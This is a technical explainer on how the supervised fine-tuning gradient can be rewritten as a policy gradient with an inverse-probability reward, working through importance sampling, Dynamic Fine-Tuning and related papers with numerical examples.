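# Cross-entropy fine-tuning rewritten as a policy gradient with an inverse-probability reward

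## Background: cross-entropy, policy gradients and importance sampling

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model on example answers, called demonstrated responses, to make them more probable. Each training step moves the model in the direction given by the gradient of the demonstrated response's log-probability. This gradient also equals a policy gradient, the basic update of reinforcement learning, with an unusual reward that grows as the model's probability of the demonstrated response falls. Researchers disagree about whether this equivalence reveals a fault in SFT.

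Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argued that the SFT gradient can be written as a policy gradient with an inverse-probability reward, and traced SFT's weak generalisation to that reward. Others have since used the same framing. *GFT* (2026) treats SFT as a degenerate case of reinforcement learning with a very sparse reward and high variance, while *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the problem to a missing "baseline". These arguments all use a few standard tools, most of them decades older than language models.

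### The supervised loss

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is one stage of post-training, which turns a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides post-training methods into three groups: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the format of instructions and answers; preference fine-tuning, which fits the model to human judgements of style and quality; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He illustrates the effect of post-training with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has not been post-trained, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and the calendar. The post-trained Tülu 3 405B answers in two sentences and stops.

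Write x for a prompt, y for a response and π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to y after x. Reinforcement learning has a name for such a distribution over actions, the policy, and the model's adjustable parameters go by the letter θ. If y* is the demonstrated response to x, the SFT loss on that example is

L(θ) = −log π(y*|x)

and training minimises the average of this over the dataset. With natural logarithms, a response to which the model gives probability 0.5 costs 0.69, and one at 0.01 costs 4.61. The name "cross-entropy" comes from a more general formula, −Σ q(y) log π(y|x), which compares the model with a target distribution q. When q puts all its probability on y*, a single term of the sum survives. Minimising the loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the data, the standard method of statistics, which under suitable conditions recovers the true distribution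 as the data grow.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Let a₁, a₂, …, aₙ be the tokens of y*. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

L(θ) = −Σ log π(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to n.

A response can have a very low probability even when each of its tokens is likely. For example, if a model assigns probability 0.9 to each of 200 tokens, the probability of the whole response is about 7 in 10 billion.

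Every term of the sum conditions on the demonstrated prefix, which is called teacher forcing. Suppose the demonstration reads "12 × 12 = 144, so the area is 144". If the model gives 142 a higher probability than 144 after the equals sign, it incurs a loss at that token, but the next prediction still conditions on the text with 144 in it. Training is efficient because a single pass through the network gives all n losses, but SFT does not train the model to continue from its own errors. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes this set-up as a sequential decision problem in which the prefix is the state and the next token is the action.

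At each position the network outputs one real number per token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

π(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), with the sum over all tokens j.

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for a three-token vocabulary give probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The derivative of log π(i) with respect to the logit zⱼ is 1 − π(i) when j = i, and −π(j) otherwise. If the demonstrated token is the third, one step of SFT therefore pushes the logits in the direction (−0.665, −0.245, +0.910), which raises the demonstrated token's logit and lowers each of the others in proportion to its current probability.

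### Expected reward and its gradient

Reinforcement learning begins from a reward r(x, y), a number that rates a response, and it has no need of a demonstration. The quantity to maximise is the average reward of the model's own responses,

J(θ) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y), with the sum over all responses y.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ. The derivation of ∇J needs one fact from calculus, the log-derivative identity ∇log π = ∇π / π, or equivalently ∇π = π ∇log π. It then takes three lines:

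∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y|x)

= Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)

= E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) ], with y sampled from π.

This is the policy gradient. The factor ∇log π(y|x) is the score, the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) gives the derivation for continuous quantities, where moving the gradient inside an integral requires some smoothness conditions. Here, responses have bounded length, so the expectation is a finite sum and moving the gradient inside it is valid.

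We can estimate the last line by sampling a few responses from the model, rating them, multiplying each response's score by its reward and averaging the results, which avoids an infeasible sum over all possible responses. The rating procedure can be a black box because the estimate doesn't use its derivative. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced a family of such algorithms, called REINFORCE, and proved that their average update points exactly along the gradient of expected reward when all parameters share the same step size. For a language model, the score of a response is the sum of its tokens' scores, so the plain version multiplies every token's score by the reward of the whole response.

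The first line assumes that the reward does not depend on θ. If it did, the product rule would add a second term, E[∇r(x, y)], and the expression above would no longer be the gradient of expected reward.

The score has a property that most of the later arguments lean on. Its mean under the model's own samples is zero:

E[∇log π(y|x)] = Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, so a parameter change that raises some must lower others, and the probability-weighted average of the scores is zero. Subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from every reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the extra term is b times zero. The baseline may vary with the prompt, but Williams's proof requires that it not depend on the sampled response.

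An example with two actions shows why subtracting a baseline helps. Let action A have probability p = 0.5 and reward 101, and let B have the remaining probability and reward 100. Expected reward is 100 + p, so its derivative with respect to p is 1. The score with respect to p is 1/p = 2 for A and −1/(1 − p) = −2 for B. A single sample therefore gives an estimate of either +202 or −200, which is correct on average but nearly useless on any one draw. With a baseline of 100.5 subtracted from the reward, the two possible estimates become 0.5 × 2 and −0.5 × −2, both exactly 1, so the baseline removes the noise without changing the mean. In real problems, a baseline does not remove the noise so completely. Williams had no theory for choosing between baselines and reported only that people generally found them to help.

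The cancellation holds for samples from π but not, in general, for samples from other distributions. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* criticizes SFT for using a baseline of zero instead of the model's current probability of success. But SFT uses only the fixed response y*, so subtracting that baseline b gives (1 − b) ∇log π(y*|x). This shrinks the gradient on prompts the model already handles well and leaves it nearly unchanged on the others. This may be a sensible way to weight examples, but it changes the expected update, which a baseline in Williams's sense never does.

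### Learning from someone else's samples

Learning is on-policy when the responses come from the current model, as the policy gradient requires, and off-policy when they come from any other source, such as people, another model, or an older copy of the same model. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, note that developers routinely run policy gradients off-policy, partly because generating fresh responses after every update takes a lot of compute. They also point out that using samples from another distribution without correction no longer gives ∇J.

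The classical correction is importance sampling, and dice are enough to explain it. Suppose someone wants the average roll of a fair die, which is 3.5, but owns only a loaded one that lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time. The raw rolls will average 4.5. The remedy is to multiply each roll by the ratio of its fair probability to its loaded probability. A six gets the weight (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3, and every other face gets (1/6)/(1/10) = 5/3. The weighted average is then

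1/2 × 1/3 × 6 + 1/10 × 5/3 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 1 + 2.5 = 3.5.

For a target distribution P, a sampling distribution Q and any function f, the mean of f under P equals the mean of (P/Q) · f under Q, where P/Q is called the importance weight. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses this identity to write a policy's expected reward as an average over a reference policy's responses, each weighted by the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. The same identity can turn an average over a dataset into an average over the model's own samples, with the ratio inverted.

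The support condition requires Q to give some probability to every outcome that contributes to the mean under P. A die that never lands on six doesn't meet this condition. If its other five faces are equally likely, the weighted average converges to 2.5, and more rolls won't correct the error. A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a language model used as the sampling distribution meets the condition for any demonstrated response, though the response's probability can be very small.

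Importance sampling becomes unreliable when the sampling distribution rarely produces an outcome that matters to the estimate. Suppose we use a loaded die that lands on six with probability 1/600 to estimate how often a fair die lands on six. The weight on a six is (1/6)/(1/600) = 100, so each roll contributes 100 with probability 1/600 and 0 otherwise. The mean is 1/6, which is correct. But in 100 rolls there is an 85% chance of seeing no six and estimating zero, and if exactly one six appears, the estimate is 1, six times too high. The variance per roll is about 16.6, against 0.14 for the fair die, so the loaded die needs roughly 120 times as many rolls for the same precision.

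Large weights make the estimate noisy because they fall on outcomes that rarely appear in the sample. Loading the die towards six instead makes the estimate less noisy than it is with a fair die. If six comes up half the time, each roll contributes 1/3 or 0, and the variance is a fifth of the fair die's. A die that always lands on six would contribute exactly 1/6 on every roll, so the estimate would have no noise. That die satisfies the support condition for this question because only sixes count towards the answer. The noise of an importance-weighted average therefore depends on which distribution supplies the samples, which the formula for the mean does not show.

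The problem is worse for long sequences, because the weight of a whole response is a product of one ratio per token. Cao and colleagues say the variance of this weight typically grows exponentially with length. For example, reweighting tosses of a fair coin to match a coin that lands heads 60% of the time multiplies the weight by 1.2 for each head and 0.8 for each tail. After 200 tosses the mean weight is still 1, but the median is about 0.017 and the variance about 2,550, so a few sequences dominate the average. Mohamed and colleagues describe the same skew for high-dimensional distributions in general. The typical weight shrinks towards zero, while rare, very large weights keep the mean at one.

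Some of the disagreement over what to call SFT is only about wording. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) classes it as off-policy, because the responses come from a teacher, and assigns each token a constant advantage of 1. (The advantage of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average.) *GFT* classes the same gradient as on-policy with an importance weight. Each label fits one way of writing the mean. In practice, SFT takes responses from the dataset and never samples from the model. If the responses were the model's own samples, a constant advantage of 1 would give an expected gradient of zero, because the scores cancel, so all the information in SFT comes from the choice of responses in the dataset.

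### Holding a quantity fixed

The remaining tool is the stop-gradient, written sg(·), which makes gradient software treat a quantity as a constant without changing its value. This matters when a weight depends on the model. For example, the derivative of p · log p with respect to p is 1 + log p, which is negative when p is below about 0.37, so a gradient ascent step would make a small probability smaller. The derivative of sg(p) · log p is p × 1/p = 1, so a gradient ascent step always raises the probability.

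Programmers use the same device to implement policy gradients. They sample a response y, compute its reward r, and use software to minimise the loss −sg(r − b) · log π(y|x). The gradient of this loss is the single-sample estimate from the derivation above, with its sign reversed because the software minimises. Setting the multiplier sg(r − b) to 1 and replacing the sampled y with the demonstrated y* gives the SFT loss.

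## The derivation step by step

The derivation starts from ∇log π(y*|x), the direction in which SFT moves the model for one prompt x, before averaging over the dataset. Wu and colleagues work through the algebra line by line in their appendix, keeping the minus sign of the loss throughout. This derivation omits the sign to make the result easier to compare with a policy gradient.

The first step turns the single term into a sum over every possible response. The indicator 1[y = y*] is 1 when y is the demonstrated response and 0 otherwise, so

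∇log π(y*|x) = Σ 1[y = y*] ∇log π(y|x), with the sum over all responses y.

Only one term of this sum can be nonzero. The second step multiplies and divides every term by the model's probability of that response, which leaves the value alone:

= Σ π(y|x) · (1[y = y*] / π(y|x)) · ∇log π(y|x).

Each term is now a probability times another quantity, and a sum of that form is a mean. The last step reads it as a mean over the model's own samples:

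= E[ (1[y = y*] / π(y|x)) ∇log π(y|x) ], with y sampled from π.

The policy gradient is E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) ], also with y sampled from π, so the two expressions match if r equals the fraction. In their main text, Wu and colleagues split the fraction into a reward (the numerator), which is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, and an importance weight, 1/π(y|x). The product of the two is the inverse-probability reward.

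The paper's appendix labels the terms differently. It treats the whole fraction as the importance weight, because the numerator is also the probability that the expert's distribution gives to y. The reward is then a constant 1. The algebra is the same under both labellings, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

Wu and colleagues claim to be the first to establish the equivalence rigorously. They list earlier papers that connected SFT with reinforcement learning more loosely, including one by Qin and Springenberg that treats SFT as a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective.

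### What the identity assumes

The second step divides by π(y|x), so the demonstrated response must have a probability above zero, which a softmax guarantees. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026), which states the identity for single tokens, assumes a finite vocabulary and strictly positive softmax probabilities.

The prompts must also come from the same distribution on both sides. *GFT* makes this explicit by writing the data distribution as P(x), the distribution of prompts, times the expert's distribution of responses, and the model's sampling distribution as the same P(x) times π(y|x). P(x) then cancels from the ratio. If the model's prompts came from live users instead of the dataset, the ratio would need another factor to correct for the different prompt distribution.

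The weight depends on the model's parameters and changes after every update, so the identity holds only if we compute the weight at the current parameters and then treat it as a constant. Suppose we instead let the reward 1[y = y*]/π(y|x) vary with θ and tried to maximise its expected value. The model produces y* with probability π(y*|x) and then receives a reward of 1/π(y*|x), so the expected reward is 1 whatever the parameters are, and its gradient is zero. The extra term from the product rule, E[∇r], equals −∇log π(y*|x), which cancels the SFT gradient. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* therefore describes the identity as an equality of expected gradients, not as the derivative of an expected reward.

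The version in Wu and colleagues' paper also needs each prompt to have a single demonstrated response, y*, because the outer average runs over prompts alone after the rewriting. *InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) avoids this restriction by keeping the average over pairs of prompt and demonstration.

The other way to lift it is to replace the indicator with a general distribution q(y|x), the expert's probability of each response. The same steps then give

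SFT update = E[ (q(y|x) / π(y|x)) ∇log π(y|x) ], with y sampled from π,

provided that π is above zero wherever q is. For a finite dataset, q is the share of a prompt's demonstrations that equal y. Suppose a prompt has three demonstrations, two of them A and one B, and the model gives A probability 0.5 and B probability 0.1. The ratio is (2/3)/0.5 ≈ 1.33 for A, (1/3)/0.1 ≈ 3.33 for B and zero for everything else. The mean over model samples is then 2/3 of A's score plus 1/3 of B's, exactly what we get by averaging the scores of the three demonstrations.

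If the model matches q, the ratio is 1 on every response and the expected update is zero, because the scores average to zero under the model's own samples. With a single demonstration, matching q would require π(y*|x) = 1.

When the demonstrations come from a teacher model, q is the teacher's output distribution. *Distill Where You Fail* describes SFT in this setting as minimising the forward KL divergence, a measure, averaged over the teacher's responses, of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. The divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the teacher's entropy. Since the student's parameters don't affect the teacher's entropy, the gradient is the same as before.

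### A three-token example

Take a vocabulary of three tokens and a response that is one token long. The model's probabilities are (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), and the demonstration is the third token. By the softmax derivative from the background section, which *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) also uses, a training step pushes the logits in the direction

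(−0.90, −0.09, +0.99).

The rewritten form reaches this vector through sampling. In 90% of draws the model produces the first token and in 9% the second. Neither matches the demonstration, so these draws contribute nothing. In the remaining 1% of draws it produces the third token, whose score is (−0.90, −0.09, +0.99). The indicator is 1 and the weight is 1/0.01 = 100, so each of these draws contributes

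100 × (−0.90, −0.09, +0.99) = (−90, −9, +99).

The mean over all draws is 0.01 × (−90, −9, +99), which is again (−0.90, −0.09, +0.99). The factor of 100 exactly offsets the 0.01 probability of the draw, and the same cancellation occurs for any positive probability. If the third token had probability 0.0001, one draw in 10,000 on average would contribute 10,000 times the score. SFT itself does not sample from the model, so it makes none of these draws.

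### Removing the weight

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to cancel the factor 1/π(y*|x) by multiplying the SFT gradient by π(y*|x), held fixed with a stop-gradient. For a whole response, the loss of Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) is

L_DFT(θ) = −sg(π(y*|x)) log π(y*|x).

(The corresponding formula in the paper's main text lacks the minus sign; the appendix has it.) Write p for π(y*|x), the model's current probability of the demonstrated response. As in the earlier stop-gradient example, the fixed factor cancels the 1/p in the derivative of log p:

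∇L_DFT = −(sg(p)/p) ∇p = −∇p.

DFT therefore performs gradient ascent on p, while SFT performs it on log p. The expected exact-match reward is also p, because a sampled response has a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A DFT step on a whole response is thus the ordinary policy gradient for this reward, computed exactly instead of estimated from samples. In the three-token example, the 1% of draws that match now contribute the score without the 1/p factor, so the mean is (−0.009, −0.0009, +0.0099), a hundredth of the SFT vector.

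On a single example with p = 0.01, DFT only shortens the step, and a learning rate 100 times higher would undo the change. DFT matters more when a batch contains several examples, because it changes their relative weights. If one demonstration has p = 0.5 and another has p = 0.01, SFT gives their scores equal weight, while DFT gives the first 50 times the weight of the second. Wu and colleagues remark that SFT and DFT share a gradient direction, which is true for each demonstration separately but not, in general, for the sum over a batch.

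Wu and colleagues also compare DFT with focal loss, a method from image recognition that multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p) raised to some power. Focal loss reduces the weight of examples the model already classifies well, whereas DFT reduces the weight of those it finds unlikely. With the power set to 2, an example at p = 0.01 keeps 98% of its weight under focal loss and 1% under DFT. They suggest that this reversal suits large language models, where they consider overfitting a bigger problem than underfitting.

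One can also derive the DFT objective from reinforcement learning. *From log π to π* (2026) starts with the expected advantage of the model's own samples and applies importance sampling in the opposite direction, so that the average is over the expert's responses and the ratio is π divided by the expert's probability. If the expert always gives the same response, that probability is 1. If every expert choice also has an advantage of 1, the objective reduces to π, whose gradient is ∇π. The paper derives this token by token, but the steps for a whole response are the same.

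This route requires that the expert can produce every response that earns a reward. If the expert always gives the same response, the average over expert responses omits any reward the others would have earned. This doesn't affect the result under the exact-match reward, because the other responses earn nothing. But if any correct answer earned a reward, the average would omit every correct answer except the demonstrated one.

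In their experiments, Wu and colleagues apply the multiplier to each token separately, because they regard weights for whole responses as numerically unstable.

### On-policy or off-policy

Wu and colleagues describe SFT in their method section as "precisely an on-policy-gradient" with a biasing weight, and in their survey of related work they claim it is equivalent to the "off-line policy gradient". The two descriptions are compatible because the demonstrations are off-policy, while the rewritten formula takes its mean over the model's own outputs.

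Rewriting the mean as an expectation over the model's own responses adds no new samples. Every response other than y* has a coefficient of zero, so the update does not depend on how good the model's other likely responses are. On-policy training would assign a reward to each response the model sampled, so its update would depend on the quality of those responses.

Even the formula is only partly on-policy when it is written for single tokens. It averages over next tokens drawn from the model, but the prefix still comes from the training data through teacher forcing, as *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* points out.

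### Who has reused the derivation

The general form with q/π is particularly useful when some of the training data come from the model itself. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3 4B attempt planning puzzles, kept the solutions that a checker accepted, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the cycle. After five rounds, the model solved an average of 154 out of 1,000 tasks in Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, up from 52.

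SFT on the current model's own valid responses provably gives the same update direction as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for valid responses and 0 for the rest. The model samples each response in proportion to its probability, so the average needs no inverse-probability correction.

For a mixture in which a share λ of the data comes from an outside source with distribution β, they derive an effective reward for valid responses proportional to

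(1 − λ) + λ β(y|x)/π(y|x).

The second term omits a constant. The ratio of the two filtered distributions includes this constant because the two sources produce valid responses at different rates. If 40% of the current model's attempts succeed and 10% of the outside source's do, the second term should be four times as large. The constant changes the balance between the two terms, so adjusting the learning rate cannot replace it.

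The experiment also departs from the theorem because its data are not a plain sample of any one model's valid responses. Corrêa and colleagues keep only the shortest valid plan for each task, and they restart each round from the original model, using the solutions from all earlier rounds. They use the result mainly to raise the safety concern that if users decide which outputs reach the web and later models train on those outputs, the users' choices act as a reward that no developer has specified.

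*GFT* uses the derivation to motivate two changes to SFT. First, because the exact-match reward credits only one response, the method scores eight responses per prompt against each other: one expert demonstration, three from a larger teacher model and four from the model in training. Second, because the weight 1/π can be large, the method multiplies the loss by sg(π), as DFT does, when π falls below a threshold, and leaves the loss unchanged above it.

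The paper's printed gradient for this loss is wrong because it includes an extra factor of 1/π. With the multiplier held fixed, the gradient of multiplier × log π is just multiplier × ∇log π. An average over a fixed set of responses has a factor of 1/π only when it is written in terms of ∇π, since ∇log π = ∇π/π. The factor multiplies ∇log π only in an average over model samples. The printed formula averages over fixed responses but still multiplies ∇log π by 1/π. Taken literally, it would give a low-probability response the full strength of SFT, when the method is meant to weaken that response's update. Software that differentiates the loss directly avoids this error.

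Sabbaghi and colleagues generalize the identity in their work on InfoSFT. They call the coefficient in the average over model samples the "effective reward", Ω(p), where p is the model's probability of the demonstrated response. In ordinary training on the dataset, the multiplier on the loss is p × Ω(p). This multiplier is 1 for SFT, where Ω = 1/p, and p for DFT, where Ω = 1.

They then look for the Ω that brings the model closest to the expert's distribution under a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point. The ideal choice depends on the expert's true probabilities, which nobody knows, so they substitute a constant, 0.93 by default. The resulting multiplier is

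p × (log(0.93/0.07) − log(p/(1 − p))), or zero where this is negative.

They apply it to each token. A demonstrated token at p = 0.01 gets a multiplier of about 0.07, one at 0.5 gets about 1.29, and one at 0.95 gets zero, so the multiplier is largest for tokens of moderate probability. DFT would use the token's probability as the multiplier, so the token at p = 0.01 counts about seven times as much as it would under DFT. The policy-gradient form is mainly notation here, and the case for the weighting depends on the separate argument about the limit on movement.

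In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the derivation to try to explain why models trained with SFT write phrases such as "Let me recheck" without correcting their errors. They separate sampling an answer from deciding whether to stop or try again. They argue that under SFT the value of each kind of action depends on the inverse probabilities of later actions of both kinds, so training cannot assign credit cleanly. They also argue that DFT removes this dependence.

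The values they derive don't reproduce the SFT gradient. The final decision to stop has a value of zero, so under their own policy-gradient formula it would receive no training signal. SFT trains that decision like any other token, with a coefficient of 1 on its score. Their own experiment compares SFT with reinforcement learning on multiplication problems, and they cite Wu and colleagues' benchmark results for the benefits of DFT.

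## Whether the inverse-probability term is a reward

In reinforcement learning, the task normally fixes the reward. A checker that gives 1 for a correct sum gives the same answer the same reward whichever model wrote it, so average reward can rank models. The average inverse-probability reward can't rank them. A model that produces y* once in a hundred attempts gets 100 on that attempt, and a model that produces it 99 times in a hundred gets about 1.01 each time, so both average exactly 1. The same holds with several demonstrations per prompt, because the mean of q/π under the model's own samples is the sum of q over all responses, which is 1.

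This average never changes, so its gradient is zero and maximising it cannot train a model. To recover the SFT gradient, we have to freeze the reward at the current parameters and recompute it after each step. Wu and colleagues write that their reinforcement-learning reading "serves solely as a theoretical lens".

If the reward is frozen when p has the value p₀, it is 1/p₀ for y* and 0 for everything else, so its expected value is p/p₀ and its gradient is ∇p/p₀. This equals the SFT gradient only while p = p₀. If a step raises p from 0.01 to 0.02, the frozen reward still gives 100∇p, twice the 50∇p that SFT gives at the new parameters.

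A reward that depends on the model isn't always a problem. Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty of β log(π/π_ref), which keeps the model close to a reference model π_ref, and Cao and colleagues count this penalty as part of the return. The penalty changes with θ, but the extra term from the product rule is −β times the mean score, which is zero, so freezing the penalty does not change the expected gradient. With the inverse-probability reward, the extra term cancels the policy gradient.

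Some methods use the extra term that comes from differentiating the reward. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a reasoning trace z before its answer, and rewards traces that make a reference answer y* more probable. The model samples the trace but not the reference answer. Since the reward depends on θ, the product rule gives two terms: an ordinary policy gradient for the trace, and a "differentiable reward term" that makes y* more probable given the trace. When the reward is log π(y*|x, z), the second term is exactly the SFT gradient on the answer. Without a trace, nothing would be sampled and only this SFT term would remain. In this derivation, SFT therefore comes entirely from differentiating the reward, which the inverse-probability reading has to rule out.

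### What SFT maximises

The expected exact-match reward is p, and the SFT loss on one demonstration is −log p. SFT therefore maximizes the logarithm of the expected exact-match reward. This objective stays the same throughout training and can be used to rank models, since a model with a higher p scores higher.

The inverse probability is the slope of the logarithm. The tangent line to log p at the current value p₀ is

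log p₀ + (p − p₀)/p₀ = p/p₀ + (log p₀ − 1).

The tangent line to log p at the current probability p₀ of the target response y* is p/p₀ + (log p₀ − 1). The first term is the expected value of the reward when it is frozen at 1/p₀ for y*, and the bracketed term does not depend on the new parameters. Each SFT step is thus a policy-gradient step on the tangent line, and recomputing the reward moves the point where the line touches the curve. When p rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the reward for y* falls from 100 to 50 because the logarithm is flatter there, not because anyone has judged the response to be worse.

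The logarithm curves below its tangent lines, so the frozen reward overstates the gain in log-probability. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the tangent line at p = 0.01 by 1, but the logarithm by only 0.69. Raising p from 0.01 to 1 would increase the line by 99 and the logarithm by 4.6.

Other rewards also give the gradient of a fixed function. If the frozen reward for y* is any function R(p), the step is R(p)∇p, the gradient of a function whose derivative is R. For a reward of 1, that function is p, the objective of DFT on a whole response. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* multiplies the SFT loss by one minus the model's success rate, which it estimates from sampled answers. If y* were the only correct answer, the success rate would be p and the step would be ((1 − p)/p)∇p, the gradient of log p − p.

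In that method, however, other correct answers also count as successes, so the success rate can change while p stays the same. In general, the steps are then not gradients of any fixed function. The paper therefore defines a new surrogate objective whenever it recomputes the weights, and its convergence theorem includes an error term for the switches. The proof controls that term only while the total number of steps is at most the square of the number of steps between weight updates, so if the weights change after every step, it covers only a one-step run. SFT avoids this problem because log p is the same function at every step.

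SFT takes the logarithm of each prompt's probability before averaging, so it can rank two models differently than expected exact-match reward does. Suppose one model has p = 0.5 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, and a second model has 0.6 and 0.005 on the same prompts. The second model has the higher expected exact-match reward, 0.3025 against 0.255, but the first has the lower SFT loss because its mean log-probability is higher, −2.65 against −2.90.

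The same applies to several demonstrations of one prompt. With two copies of answer A and one of answer B, SFT maximises 2/3 log π(A) + 1/3 log π(B). This is an average over separate exact-match rewards, not the logarithm of the chance of producing either answer. A model with π(A) = 0.98 and π(B) = 0.01 gives one of the two answers 99% of the time, but its SFT loss is 1.55. A model with π(A) = 0.6 and π(B) = 0.3 does so only 90% of the time, but its loss is lower, at 0.74.

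### One gradient, many rewards

Wu and colleagues call the implicit reward sparse because it is zero for every response except y*, and they argue that this sparsity worsens the harm from the inverse probability. But the mean score is zero, so we can subtract a baseline from the reward without changing the expected gradient. The natural baseline is the mean reward, 1, which changes the reward for y* to (1 − p)/p and the reward for every other response to −1.

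In the three-token example with probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and the third token as the demonstration, subtracting 1 from each reward gives −1, −1 and 99. The mean update is still (−0.90, −0.09, +0.99). No token now has a reward of zero, so the reward's sparsity depends on how the gradient is written. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* uses the same subtraction to show that having negative coefficients doesn't distinguish SFT from methods such as entropy minimisation.

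A weaker form of the complaint still applies after the subtraction, because every response other than y* gets the same reward, so a nearly correct response is rewarded no more than nonsense. For a single token whose logits can vary independently, this is a real property of the update. The gradient on each logit is the corresponding token's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the mean, so the gradient determines the rewards up to an additive constant.

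The gradient constrains the reward far less for whole responses. Matching a given gradient imposes one equation per parameter, while the reward has one unknown per possible response. A model with 7 billion parameters gives 7 billion equations, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens. Many different rewards therefore produce the same parameter update, including rewards that score some wrong answers higher than others.

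The reward also depends on which distribution the average is taken over. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* writes SFT as an average over demonstrations, with a reward of 1, a baseline of zero and no inverse probability. Responses outside the dataset never enter this average, so their reward could be anything, and we can't say whether the reward is sparse.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) also treats ordinary SFT as the case where every reward is +1 and the data distribution is fixed. In its more general objective, a response's reward and its share of the data appear only as a product. Two copies of response A and one of response B, all with a reward of 1, give the same objective as equal numbers of A and B with rewards of 4/3 and 2/3. So the update doesn't determine the reward, even for responses in the dataset.

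Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derive yet another reward by asking a different question: under what reward would the current model already be optimal? They begin with a standard aim of imitation learning, which is to make the model's distribution over prefixes and next tokens match the expert's, and add a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. They then rewrite this as a search over rewards, with an inner problem of finding the best model for each reward. The inner problem has a known solution, in which

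r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + V(s₀) − V(sₜ).

Here V(s₀) and V(sₜ) are the expected future returns at the prompt and at the end of the text being considered. Substituting this formula turns the search over rewards into a search over models. If total variation measures the mismatch with the expert, the objective becomes the SFT objective, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, plus terms treated as constants.

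This reward increases as y* becomes more likely, while the inverse-probability reward decreases. Suppose training raises the probability of y* from 0.01, its value under the reference model, to 0.1. With β = 1, the logarithmic term for y* rises from 0 to 2.3, while the inverse-probability reward falls from 100 to 10. This reward's logarithmic term is also negative for responses that have lost probability, so the reward is not sparse.

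If we froze the logarithmic reward and ran KL-penalised reinforcement learning with it, the model would not change either. Cao and colleagues show that, at the optimum, reward minus penalty is the same for every response the reference model can produce. The scores then cancel, so the policy gradient is zero. The logarithmic reward describes what the model has already learned relative to where it started, rather than the next update, as the inverse-probability reward does.

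The derivation treats the convex conjugate of total variation, which the rewriting requires, as the identity function. This is correct only for rewards between −1/2 and 1/2, but a log-ratio can fall outside that range. The identity function without bounds is the conjugate of a stricter measure of mismatch, which is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and infinite otherwise. The link between SFT and the logarithmic reward still holds under this stricter measure, but the link with total variation holds only when the rewards stay between −1/2 and 1/2.

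The choice of reward matters because each paper uses it to identify a different fault and propose a different remedy. Wu and colleagues find that the weight is too large, so they multiply the loss by the model's probability. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* identifies a missing baseline and multiplies the loss by one minus the success rate. Wang, Cheng and colleagues find that the KL penalty disappears on differentiation, and they recommend a smaller learning rate. They report that with a smaller rate, a model's win rate on an instruction-following benchmark rose from 15.6% to 21.5%, measured after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

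Two of these remedies weight examples in opposite ways. If y* is the only correct answer and p = 0.01, whole-response DFT gives the example a weight of 0.01, and the success-rate rule gives it 0.99. At p = 0.9, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Both papers report gains over plain SFT, though on different models and training data. Both diagnoses are consistent with the SFT gradient, so rewriting the gradient can't show which examples should get more weight.

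### The importance weight that SFT leaves out

A more conventional derivation, which *From log π to π* also uses, keeps the reward fixed. For the exact-match reward and training responses from a distribution q, it gives the correct off-policy gradient:

∇p = E[ (π(y|x)/q(y|x)) · 1[y = y*] · ∇log π(y|x) ], with y sampled from q.

The importance weight reduces to π(y*|x) if q puts all its probability on y*. SFT is this estimator without the weight, so it is missing a factor of π, whereas Wu and colleagues find an unwanted factor of 1/π in it. Both derivations lead to DFT on whole responses. But here the reward depends only on the response, and the weight corrects for the source of the data, as importance weights usually do.

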